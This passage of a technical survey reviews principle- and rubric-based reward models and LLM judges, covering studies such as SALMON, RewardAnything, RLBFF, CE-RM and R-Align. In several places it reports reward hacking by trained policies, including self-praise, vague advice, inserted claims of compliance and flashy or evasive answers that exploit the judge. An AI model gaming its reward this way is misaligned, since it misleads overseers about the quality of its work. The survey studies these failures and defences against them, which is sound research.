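*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early reward model of this kind. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote two answers to each prompt and compared them under each of ten principles, including "Concise" and "Comprehensive". The researchers repeated each comparison with the answers in reverse order, because language models can favour an answer for its position.

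They also wrote an opposite for each principle. Each training example contained a prompt, two answers and a random selection of principles, some of them replaced by their opposites. The principle with the largest score difference between the two answers decided which one the reward model should prefer. Sun and colleagues give this example:

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
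| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical, reversed | 3 | 5 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 |

B is the more ethical answer, but the example reverses the ethical principle, so that principle favours A and the label is A. With the ordinary ethical principle, the label would be B, even though A scores higher on the other two principles and the totals are tied at 11. The instructions in the reward model's input say that a good answer should meet all the criteria, but the labels train it to follow whichever criterion separates the answers most.

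Training on reversed principles makes the reward model depend on the principle's wording, because the ethical answer is not always the preferred one. It also trains the model to prefer offensive content when a principle calls for it. Some of the opposites are questionable too, since the opposite of "Concise" is defined as an answer that avoids addressing the task, not a long answer.

By their own count, Sun and colleagues used no human preference labels for their final assistant, Dromedary-2, only six worked examples and 31 principles. But they first trained the reward model on existing preference data, including 160,000 human judgments from hh-rlhf. The reward model therefore still depended on human judgments, though following principles meant they didn't have to collect more.

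### Adding a principle to stop a hack

During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues sampled three principles for each prompt from a list of 14. In early experiments, the policy learned three ways to raise its reward without improving its answers. It gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary teaching material, such as a second worked example after solving a mathematics problem. The researchers added a principle against each behaviour and kept the same reward model. Under the principle against self-praise, the AI should avoid commenting on its own response.

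They tested the effect on self-praise separately, using pairs from hh-rlhf. With principles about helpfulness, the reward model chose the more helpful answer in 72.1% of ordinary pairs. The researchers then added a sentence, apparently to the worse answer in each pair, claiming that the answer was helpful, accurate and safe. Accuracy fell to 17.3%. With the new principles, accuracy was 89.8% on the altered pairs and 69.8% on the ordinary ones.

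The new principles clearly changed how the model responded to self-praise. But 89.8% is much higher than its accuracy on ordinary pairs, so it must often have rejected an answer for containing praise rather than for being less helpful. This would help less in real training, where good answers may also contain praise. The original weakness to self-praise probably came from the labeller. When Sun and colleagues asked the language model itself to pick the more helpful answer, it was right in only 20.0% of the pairs with added praise.

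Sun and colleagues call the three added principles markedly effective, but they don't report how often policies showed each habit with and without them. Dromedary-2 improved overall during reinforcement learning, from 6.91 to 7.37 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4. However, the reward in that run also included a bonus for long answers to general questions, so the principles were not the only influence on the score. A developer also has to notice a hack before writing a principle against it.

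In another experiment, the researchers trained the base model for 20 to 50 steps under different sets of principles. Harmlessness principles raised accuracy on harmlessness questions from 91% to 93% but lowered it on helpfulness questions from 90% to 86%. Honesty principles raised accuracy on honesty questions from 77% to 80%. Accuracy mostly moved in the intended direction, but the test has only 221 questions in four categories, so a change of two percentage points within a category is about one question.

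### RewardAnything and RABench

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style for the generative reward model RewardAnything. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. Four language models scored and ranked a set of answers by how well each answer met a principle. An algorithm then found the longest ranking in which at least three of the four models supported the order of each pair of answers. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

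The reward model itself was trained with GRPO, starting from Qwen3-8B. For each example, the model wrote several assessments, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. Training reinforced the assessments that agreed best with the consensus ranking and followed the required format. Ranking mistakes were penalised more when the difference in quality was large. For example, if three answers deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, ranking the second above the first is penalised more than swapping the second and third.

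RABench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark for following principles, contains 1,002 rankings under the 50 unused principles. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted.

| Grader | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a scalar reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
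| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus nearly matched GPT-4.1, and removing the principles lowered its score by 14.5 points. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the four models that created the reference rankings, and RewardAnything learned from the same four. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a grader interprets principles the way these models do.

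The training method mattered as much as the principles. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct assessments from the same data, without reinforcement learning, it scored 62.3%, well below its score before this training. They suggest that it memorized the examples.

They also trained a policy with RewardAnything, using 2,000 safety prompts and one detailed principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and avoid refusing safe requests. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original Qwen3-8B and offered alternatives more often when it refused. Its general answers also beat those of a policy trained with a conventional Skywork reward model, although the judge was again GPT-4.1, which had helped label RewardAnything's training data.

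### Which wording works

Yu and colleagues also compared principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, which often pairs a short correct answer with a detailed wrong one. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to consider length only if accuracy was equal. It did clearly worse when told to weigh accuracy and length equally.

Listing goals without ranking them could make results worse. The instruction "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" did worse than "Good responses are preferred", probably because each answer in a hard pair meets one of the two goals, so the longer instruction doesn't determine which answer is better. The best instruction ranked correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and stated that a short correct answer beats a detailed wrong one.

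This last rule describes almost exactly what the hard part of RM-Bench tests. The result shows that a good principle can overcome a preference for length, but a developer who hasn't noticed that preference would have no reason to write such a rule.

### Principles from written feedback

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took their principles from people's comments in HelpSteer3-Feedback. Up to three people explain in a paragraph what is good or bad about an answer. A language model extracted principles such as "code readability" from each comment, along with a verdict of yes, no or partly on whether the answer met each principle, and the words that supported the verdict.

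The researchers discarded the "partly" verdicts and kept a principle only if everyone who had commented on the answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, and merging those that meant the same left 33,000. The final data contain 1,414 distinct principles, most often about clarity, accuracy and relevance. In a check of 126 examples, a majority of three people agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

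They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is ln P(yes) − ln P(no), as in the mitochondria example. Two answers with P(yes) of 0.95 and 0.99 get rewards of 2.9 and 4.6, so GRPO can still reinforce the better one, whereas a plain yes or no would score them equally. The model generates only one token, which takes less than a tenth of a second, while generative reward models that reason first take more than ten seconds.

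### A comparison on matched data

Wang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on overall preferences between answers to the same prompts. They compared it with their own model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the latter of which mostly tests whether a grader can identify correct answers. Two other versions help show where the gains came from.

| Training labels | Principle at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
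|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (Bradley–Terry) | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Helpful or not | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles | Accuracy of information | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles | Chosen for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full method gained 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. The prompts and answers were the same, but the labels differed. Some of the gain may come from better labels, since a paragraph of feedback contains more information than a choice between two answers. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the advantage was only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

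The gain on RM-Bench came from the hard pairs, where style is misleading. The full method scored 80.5 on these, compared with 64.2 for the Bradley–Terry model. On easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, the full method scored 85.5 and the Bradley–Terry model 89.2. Stating the principle seems to have made the reward model rely less on style.

On JudgeBench, most of the gain depended on choosing a principle for each part of the test. For reasoning questions, Wang and colleagues used "ethical compliance", and the model scored 74.5, compared with 69.4 with "accuracy of information". For knowledge questions, the model scored 74.0 with "accuracy" and 70.1 with "accuracy of information", although the two mean nearly the same. The scores vary with the wording in ways that its meaning doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they selected these principles. If they tried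 several and kept those with the highest scores, the comparison overstates the benefit.

### Accuracy and completeness on PrincipleBench

PrincipleBench, the researchers' own benchmark, contains 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three people agreed that one answer satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Unlike the probing studies, it tests accuracy and missing information separately. The table includes RewardAnything, which Wang and colleagues also tested.

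| What the principle covers | Bradley–Terry, no principle | RLBFF scalar model | RewardAnything-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5 | 89.4 | 61.7 |
| Essential information | 88.8 | 92.1 | 80.9 |
| Meeting all requirements | 90.7 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Clarity | 84.4 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| Relevance | 89.8 | 94.9 | 62.7 |
| No repetition | 89.7 | 100 | 82.1 |
| Correct language | 83.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| All pairs | 89.5 | 91.6 | 73.5 |

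The Bradley–Terry model, trained only on overall preferences, chose the accurate answer in 91.5% of the relevant pairs and the one with the essential information in 88.8%. This is good evidence that preference labels can teach a reward model to favour accurate and complete answers. It doesn't show that the model checks facts or looks for omissions, because the inaccurate answers may also have been worse in other ways. Stating the principle helped most on the repetition and clarity pairs, while results on the accuracy pairs were slightly better without it. The overall difference between the two models is about ten pairs.

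RewardAnything's low scores are partly due to stricter marking. It compares answers side by side, and Wang and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right answer in both orders. On JudgeBench, the model chose correctly 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Their own generative model, which scores answers one at a time, also reached only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. They suggest that models trained to reason concentrate on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity. But that doesn't explain why this model also did worse than their scalar model on accuracy (84.0% against 89.4%).

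Wang and colleagues used the generative model to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each training prompt had its own principle, which only the reward model received. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. But the generative model also reasons before scoring, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the principles.

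### Testing whether the model uses the principle

PrincipleBench is meant to test whether models follow principles, but a Bradley–Terry model that receives no principle scores 89.5% on it, because an answer that repeats itself or leaves out something essential is usually the worse answer anyway. RABench has a similar problem. The language models that wrote its answers differ in ability, and the stronger ones probably follow the principle better and also write better answers in general. This may be why FsfairX, a scalar model never trained to follow principles, did as well as Qwen3-8B on RABench.

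High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a reward model would change its ranking when a developer changes the principle. A stricter test would use pairs like the short and long answers about mitochondria and have the model rank each pair under both principles. A model that ignored the principle would rank each pair the same way both times and score exactly 50%, however well it judged general quality.

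## Who writes the criteria, and when

A reward model that follows stated principles perfectly can still reward the wrong things if the principles are poor. Experts can write good ones, but having them write a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts is expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. They may give it only the prompt or include the answers too, which affects the criteria it writes and how well they work in training.

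### Principles a judge writes for itself

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it as judges. Each judge scored answers without principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with filtered principles. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each example, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. They tested the judges on the Chat Hard section of the RewardBench benchmark and the IFEval section of the PPE benchmark. IFEval tests whether a judge can tell which answer obeys checkable instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

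| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma, Chat Hard | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Written by the judge | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The researchers conclude that self-written principles barely improve performance. Three of the four columns fit this conclusion, but on Chat Hard, Gemma gained 4.9 points from its own principles and another 4.0 from the filtered ones. GPT-4o wrote the filtered principles, so some of the additional gain may come from its being a stronger writer.

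The filter requires the right answer, which a judge doesn't know when it scores a policy. The bottom row therefore shows what good principles could do, but not that a judge can find them. The filter also keeps principles that lead to the right verdict for a bad reason, such as "be concise" when the better answer happens to be shorter. Principles can also pass by luck. If every verdict were a coin toss, at least one of four attempts would be right 94% of the time.

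Judges also do worse with their own criteria than with criteria written by people. *RubricBench* (2026) calls this the rubric gap and finds that extra computation at test time doesn't close it. The benchmark's judges derive their rubrics from the instruction without seeing the answers, so hiding the answers isn't enough to remove the gap either. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a version of this method, used as a baseline, in which the judge reads only the prompt, outlines what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven questions to check.

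### Training a judge to write principles

Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles, with a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The resulting judge, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a question and all the candidate answers. It writes principles for that case, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

The researchers first fine-tune the model on sampled assessments. They discard assessments that give the top score to the wrong answer, as well as questions that the model gets right every time. They then train the model with GRPO, where an assessment earns 1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. The principles have no separate reward, so training reinforces whatever principles appear in assessments with correct verdicts.

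DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks when it generated principles and 67.5 when it didn't. Adding up the scores from 32 assessments, each with its own principles, raised the average to 71.0. But a scalar model trained on compatible data did better on the part of PPE that tests correctness, scoring 66.7 against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8. The researchers left training policies with DeepSeek-GRM to future work.

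As with other generative reward models, the written reasons may not cause the verdict. For some training examples, the researchers told the model which answer was best before it wrote its assessment. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

Writing more principles doesn't solve the correctness problem. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three judges. One was trained to cover many principles, merged from several sampled assessments. Another worked out its own solution before judging the answers on up to about three principles. The third was trained on ordinary assessments. After reinforcement learning, the many-principles judge scored higher than the ordinary judge on preference tasks (71.0 vs. 68.9) but lower on correctness tasks (71.5 vs. 76.4). The judge that worked out its own solution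 scored 71.0 on preference and 77.7 on correctness. For factual and mathematical questions, working out the answer seems to help more than adding principles.

### Criteria from preferred and rejected answers

Preference data can be used to find criteria that matter for a particular prompt. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. In one example, the user asks for "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The rubric asks for a negative sentence that preserves the original meaning and grammatical structure. A model that saw only the request might not have thought of the last two requirements, but the rejected answer makes them obvious.

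The same language model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict disagrees with the label. They use the remaining rubrics to train a generator that writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a separate judge that compares two answers using that rubric. Unlike ARGO, this method produces a new rubric for each prompt.

This 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1 across the paper's benchmarks, while the Qwen model it started from averaged 57.7 when prompted to write a rubric and then judge. The researchers trained both the generator and the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of contrasting answers. In the same paper, adding a rubric step to a commercial judge raised its average from 64.9 to 71.3. The judge's score rose from 13.2 to 42.5 on a test of precise instruction following but fell from 89.6 to 79.6 on ordinary chat.

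Contrasting two answers can't reveal a requirement that both meet or both fail. If a user asks for a reply in Spanish and both answers are in Spanish, the language doesn't explain the preference, so the rubric may omit it. A policy trained on that rubric could then reply in English without losing any reward.

### Principle drift

Reading the answer first can also change the standard. Suppose a judge grades answers to the mitochondria question one at a time. It reads an answer full of metaphors, lists vivid language as a criterion and gives a score of 9. It then reads a plain, accurate answer, lists accuracy and gives an 8. Each score may be fair by its own criteria, but GRPO would reinforce the first answer more than the second.

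*Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this shift principle drift. It describes how policies learn to exploit the shift with flashy or evasive answers. The remedy is to have the judge write its criteria from the question alone and keep them fixed while it grades. The judge built this way is called IP-GRM, short for independent principle generative reward model. Its design requires that

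I(P; R | Q) = 0,

where P stands for the principles, R for the answer and Q for the question. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. At zero, once the question is known, the answer reveals nothing more about which principles the judge will use. A developer can also generate the principles once and reuse them for every answer in a GRPO group, which saves computation.

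IP-GRM's developers built a dataset of about 8,000 examples to fine-tune the 16-billion-parameter model, then used its rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter policy for creative writing. The ICML paper reports that policies trained with the method were more stable during training, harder to fool and better at creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks. Even with fixed criteria, however, a judge may apply them inconsistently, for example by interpreting "clear" more generously for an answer it already favors.

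*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides separate evidence that seeing a text influences the criteria a model writes. For a task of writing research paper sections, a model wrote some rubrics with the original human-written section in view. Under both judges, these rubrics gave the human text a larger lead over a model's version than the other rubrics did. The human text may well have deserved to win, but rubrics like these favour answers that resemble the text their writer had read.

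### What the order does to a policy

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written from the question alone with criteria written with the answer in view. In both cases Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, scored answers one at a time. Using the question alone was better by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. These benchmarks have two, four and six answers per question, so the advantage grew with the number of answers, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

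The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, that writes criteria from the question alone. For each training question, it writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score the preferred answer twice and the rejected answer twice. Each of the preferred answer's scores is compared with each of the rejected answer's, and the reward for the set is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher. If the preferred answer gets 8 and 6 and the rejected one gets 7 and 5, the preferred answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the reward is 0.75.

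Sharing criteria matters because the choice of criteria can change a score considerably. Qwen3-4B, the model that CE-RM-4B started from, scored the same answer repeatedly. The variance of its scores was 0.62 under one set of criteria and 1.42 when it wrote new criteria each time, so roughly half of the variation in the second case came from the criteria. If each answer in a GRPO group had its own criteria, training would treat some of this noise as a difference in quality.

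Hu and colleagues tested the effect on policies by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. For comparison, they trained another judge that wrote its criteria and assessment together after reading the answer. They scored the policies on two versions of Arena-Hard, where language models judge the answers.

| Judge used in training | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
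|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Criteria written with the answer in view | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The order seems to matter, because the confidence intervals of the two trained policies don't overlap in any column. But CE-RM-4B was also trained with separate rewards for its criteria and its assessments, and the other judge wasn't, so the gap may partly reflect the training method. The test with Qwen3-Max, which involved no training, favoured the same order, but by a much smaller margin.

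Most of CE-RM-4B's improvement during reinforcement learning came from applying criteria better, and a smaller part came from writing better criteria. Before this training, its accuracy averaged 76.5% on the three benchmarks. The fully trained judge reached 80.0% with criteria written by the earlier version and 81.1% with its own.

Criteria fixed in advance can miss something that only an answer reveals, such as an unusual error or a good approach nobody expected. Hu and colleagues therefore let the judge adjust a score for qualities the criteria don't cover. This flexibility, however, lets the answer influence the standard again.

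### Agreement with experts

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) checked generated criteria against the rubrics in RubricBench, which experts wrote from the instruction alone. Liu, also a lead author of *OpenRubrics*, now argues that writing a rubric by contrasting answers biases it towards whatever separates those particular answers.

The ReVeR system learns from a stronger model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and then judges each answer separately. The researchers used the preference labels only afterwards, to discard examples in which the preferred answer didn't score higher, and kept 30,310 of 41,388. They also made a second version by training the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher.

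The table compares both versions with Rubric-RM (the *OpenRubrics* system) and Rubric-ARM, which trains its rubric writer and judge together on preference pairs. Agreement is an F1 score, which combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of the rubric's criteria that match an expert's. The last column gives the average benchmark score of a Qwen2.5-7B policy after GRPO, compared with 53.9 before training.

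| Rubric system | Agreement, chat | Agreement, instruction following | Preference accuracy | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 22.8 | 32.2 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 23.6 | 34.9 | 66.3 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, first version | 32.1 | 46.3 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, further training | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 57.4 |

ReVeR's first version came closest to matching the experts' criteria, but it covered only 31.1% of them on chat prompts. Its lead may be partly due to a newer teacher model. Its judge can also run programs to check requirements such as word counts, which could explain some of the policy's improvement. Rubric-ARM ranked answers more accurately than Rubric-RM but produced a worse policy, which had learned to add claims of compliance to its answers.

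The further training raised preference accuracy by a point but moved the rubrics away from the experts' criteria. A rubric earned no reward if the two answers tied. Two Spanish answers tie on the rule "write entirely in Spanish", whereas a score from 0 to 100 for accuracy will usually separate them. Training therefore favoured general qualities over strict requirements. On instruction-following prompts, the share of strict rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and requirements such as writing in Spanish were among the criteria that dropped out. Training on preference pairs can thus narrow a rubric even if its writer never reads the answers.

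Losing these requirements had no consistent effect on policies in these training runs. The further-trained version gave the better policy under GRPO, while the first version did slightly better under DPO (57.9 against 57.4). A benchmark of preference accuracy could not have revealed the missing requirements.

### Criteria added during training

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria as the policy changes. Its rubrics average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert questions in science and mathematics.

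At each step, the current policy and an earlier version each write eight answers to a prompt. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and turns any difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric. A grader checks every answer in the group against the full list, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights.

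The researchers give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The original rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks, so GRPO can't distinguish between them. If the method added a criterion worth 3 points for the remark about specificity, the first answer would score 12/12 and the second 9/12.

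The researchers also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of stated and unstated criteria. The error in a training update is then at most

G · (sum of the absolute weights of the unstated criteria),

where G is a typical size for the policy's gradient. If the unstated criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the first reduces the sum from 5 to 2. This holds only if the new criterion is part of the true standard and has the right weight.

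The method improved on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8% on tests that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a set of difficult science questions. The policy, again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also did better on held-out prompts when graded by human-written rubrics that contained none of the added criteria, so the gain didn't come only from grading the policy by criteria it had helped to create.

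Using the same criteria for every answer in a group avoids the unfair comparisons that principle drift causes when each answer has its own. But the criteria still depend on what the policy writes, because o3-mini's instructions bar it from using its own knowledge to add criteria that aren't based on one of the answers. If every answer omits a necessary warning and the original rubric doesn't mention it, no new criterion will cover it. The criteria can also repeat the policy's mistakes. The researchers present the claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky as a desirable addition, but sulfur dioxide does this too.

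## Whether judges follow the criteria they are given

Good criteria improve a reward only if the judge applies them. Preferences the judge learned in earlier training can affect its verdict even when the prompt states a different standard.

### When the criteria oppose the usual choice

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, gave judges the same two answers under opposing criteria, the kind of test suggested earlier for reward models. They built it from 10,794 LMArena comparisons, limited to creative and everyday requests that don't depend on technical accuracy. GPT-4o read each request and both answers, then wrote two sets of criteria, one to favour each answer. When a user had picked a winner, one set therefore favoured the answer the user had rejected. Two annotators found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of 50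 sampled cases, so either could usually win reasonably.

The table gives accuracy in percent on topics held out from training.

| Grader | Criteria agree with the vote | Criteria oppose the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without criteria | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| CRM-4B (Qwen3-4B trained to follow criteria) | 97.0 | 97.5 |

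The judges mostly followed the criteria, but all except CRM-4B were less accurate when the criteria opposed the user's choice. Jia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 models absorbed the crowd's preferences in training and that these still influence their verdicts. GPT-4o might also have written weaker criteria for the answers users rejected, which would lower accuracy even if the judges were unbiased. CRM-4B's results count against this explanation, because it was equally accurate with both kinds of criteria and so must have found enough information in the opposing ones. However, CRM-4B was trained on criteria written by GPT-4o and may have learned to interpret its wording.

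When the researchers replaced a minority of the criteria opposing the user's vote with ones favouring it, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%, and CRM-4B's from 97.5% to 93.5%. They didn't run the reverse test, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from learned preferences and how much from the conflict between criteria.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a much worse result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. A small language model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria for 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. The judge's verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama.

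Some of these unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because a reversed criterion isn't always an exact negation of the original. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend an ambulance, and the reversed version requires it to advise against one. An answer that never mentions ambulances fails both. The researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand but don't report how many were exact negations.

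Judges can also confuse passing with failing when a criterion is negative. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. The error doesn't reflect a preference for questions, and a developer could probably prevent it by wording the criterion positively.

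Judges have expectations even about the numbers on a scale. A judge following a rubric should choose the same description of quality for an answer whether 1 or 5 is the best score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by renumbering the levels without changing their descriptions, then converting the scores back to the original scale. In 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, renumbering never improved the consistency of the scores and often reduced it.

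### Reasons fitted to the verdict

A judge can also choose its reasons to fit a verdict. In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, training mainly for correct verdicts improved the verdicts but made judgments on individual criteria less accurate. That training didn't reward the model for judging each criterion correctly, so a model that had already chosen the first answer could favor it on every criterion without penalty.

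Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate check on each criterion. They trained another language model, with 4 billion parameters, to take a prompt, two answers and a single criterion, and to decide whether the first answer wins, the second wins or they tie. This checker never receives the other criteria or the final verdict, so it can't adjust its decision to fit them. It also stays fixed while the main model trains. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

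reward = (1 if the final verdict is right, otherwise 0) + share of criterion verdicts that match the checker's.

In the mitochondria example, suppose the model lists accuracy, concision, clarity and technical detail, and rates the short answer better on all four. The checker's ratings match on accuracy and concision, but they show a tie on clarity and favor the long answer on technical detail. The model earns 1 for the verdict and 0.5 for the criteria. It would have earned 2 if it had matched the checker on every criterion and still chosen the short answer.

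The full method, STEP-GRM, also uses reference rubrics to teach the model which criteria to consider. It reached 65.75% accuracy on single criteria and 76.68% on verdicts, compared with 54.28% and 74.93% after training for verdicts alone. With the reference rubrics but no checker, accuracy on single criteria was only 56.45%, so most of the gain depended on the checker. Some of the gain may reflect a shared interpretation, though, because the checker learned from the judgments of one Qwen model, and another Qwen model turned the human feedback into the reference verdicts used to measure accuracy.

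*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a right verdict with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness." In the paper's example, a user says they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and offers tips in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. The judge correctly chooses the first, but only because bullet points are easier to scan.

To measure how often judges reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons, Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each preference, based on human comments where these existed. It then checked whether a judge's assessment contained the decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a generative reward model. Gemini 3 Pro's own share was 5.6%, but it had written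 the reference reasons. The check can also count a judge's good reason as wrong because the reference doesn't mention it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used people's reasons more directly. They divided the comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points and measured how many of these a judge found. In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer. o3 found three of the four human reasons, including that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3-mini found none, and praised the winning answer for its label, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

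Both groups then trained judges to give good reasons as well as correct verdicts. In R-Align, an assessment gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and another language model finds that the reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the human reasons. The table compares their results with those of STEP-GRM, in percent.

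| Measure | Before this training | Trained for verdicts | Trained for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single criteria (Chen and colleagues) | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| Correct verdicts with matching reasons (Lai and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter judge) | 60.0 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Human reasons found (Wang and colleagues) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |

Training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons worse in all three studies. Wang and colleagues also found that it raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reward included the reasons, that share fell to 0.05%. The improvement carried over poorly to a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, where the share of human reasons that the judge found rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

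Judges that give better reasons seem to produce better policies. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each judge and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 59.4 when the judge was trained only for verdicts and 61.7 when it was also trained for reasons. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the scores were 57.6 and 59.7, compared with 58.1 for an untrained judge of that size. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy scored 62.0 on creative writing with a judge trained only for verdicts and 69.1 with one also trained for reasons. The gain on difficult requests was small enough to be due to chance.

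Lai and colleagues argue that verdict accuracy hardly predicts how well a judge will train a policy. Across seven judges on HelpSteer3, verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality, compared with 0.95 for the share of cases in which both the verdict and the reasons were right. But this gap depends heavily on RRM-32B, which judged about as accurately as Qwen3-14B yet caused the policy's quality to collapse while its reward kept rising. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for the combined measure. Checking the reasons is still useful, mainly because it identified RRM-32B as the one seriously harmful judge.

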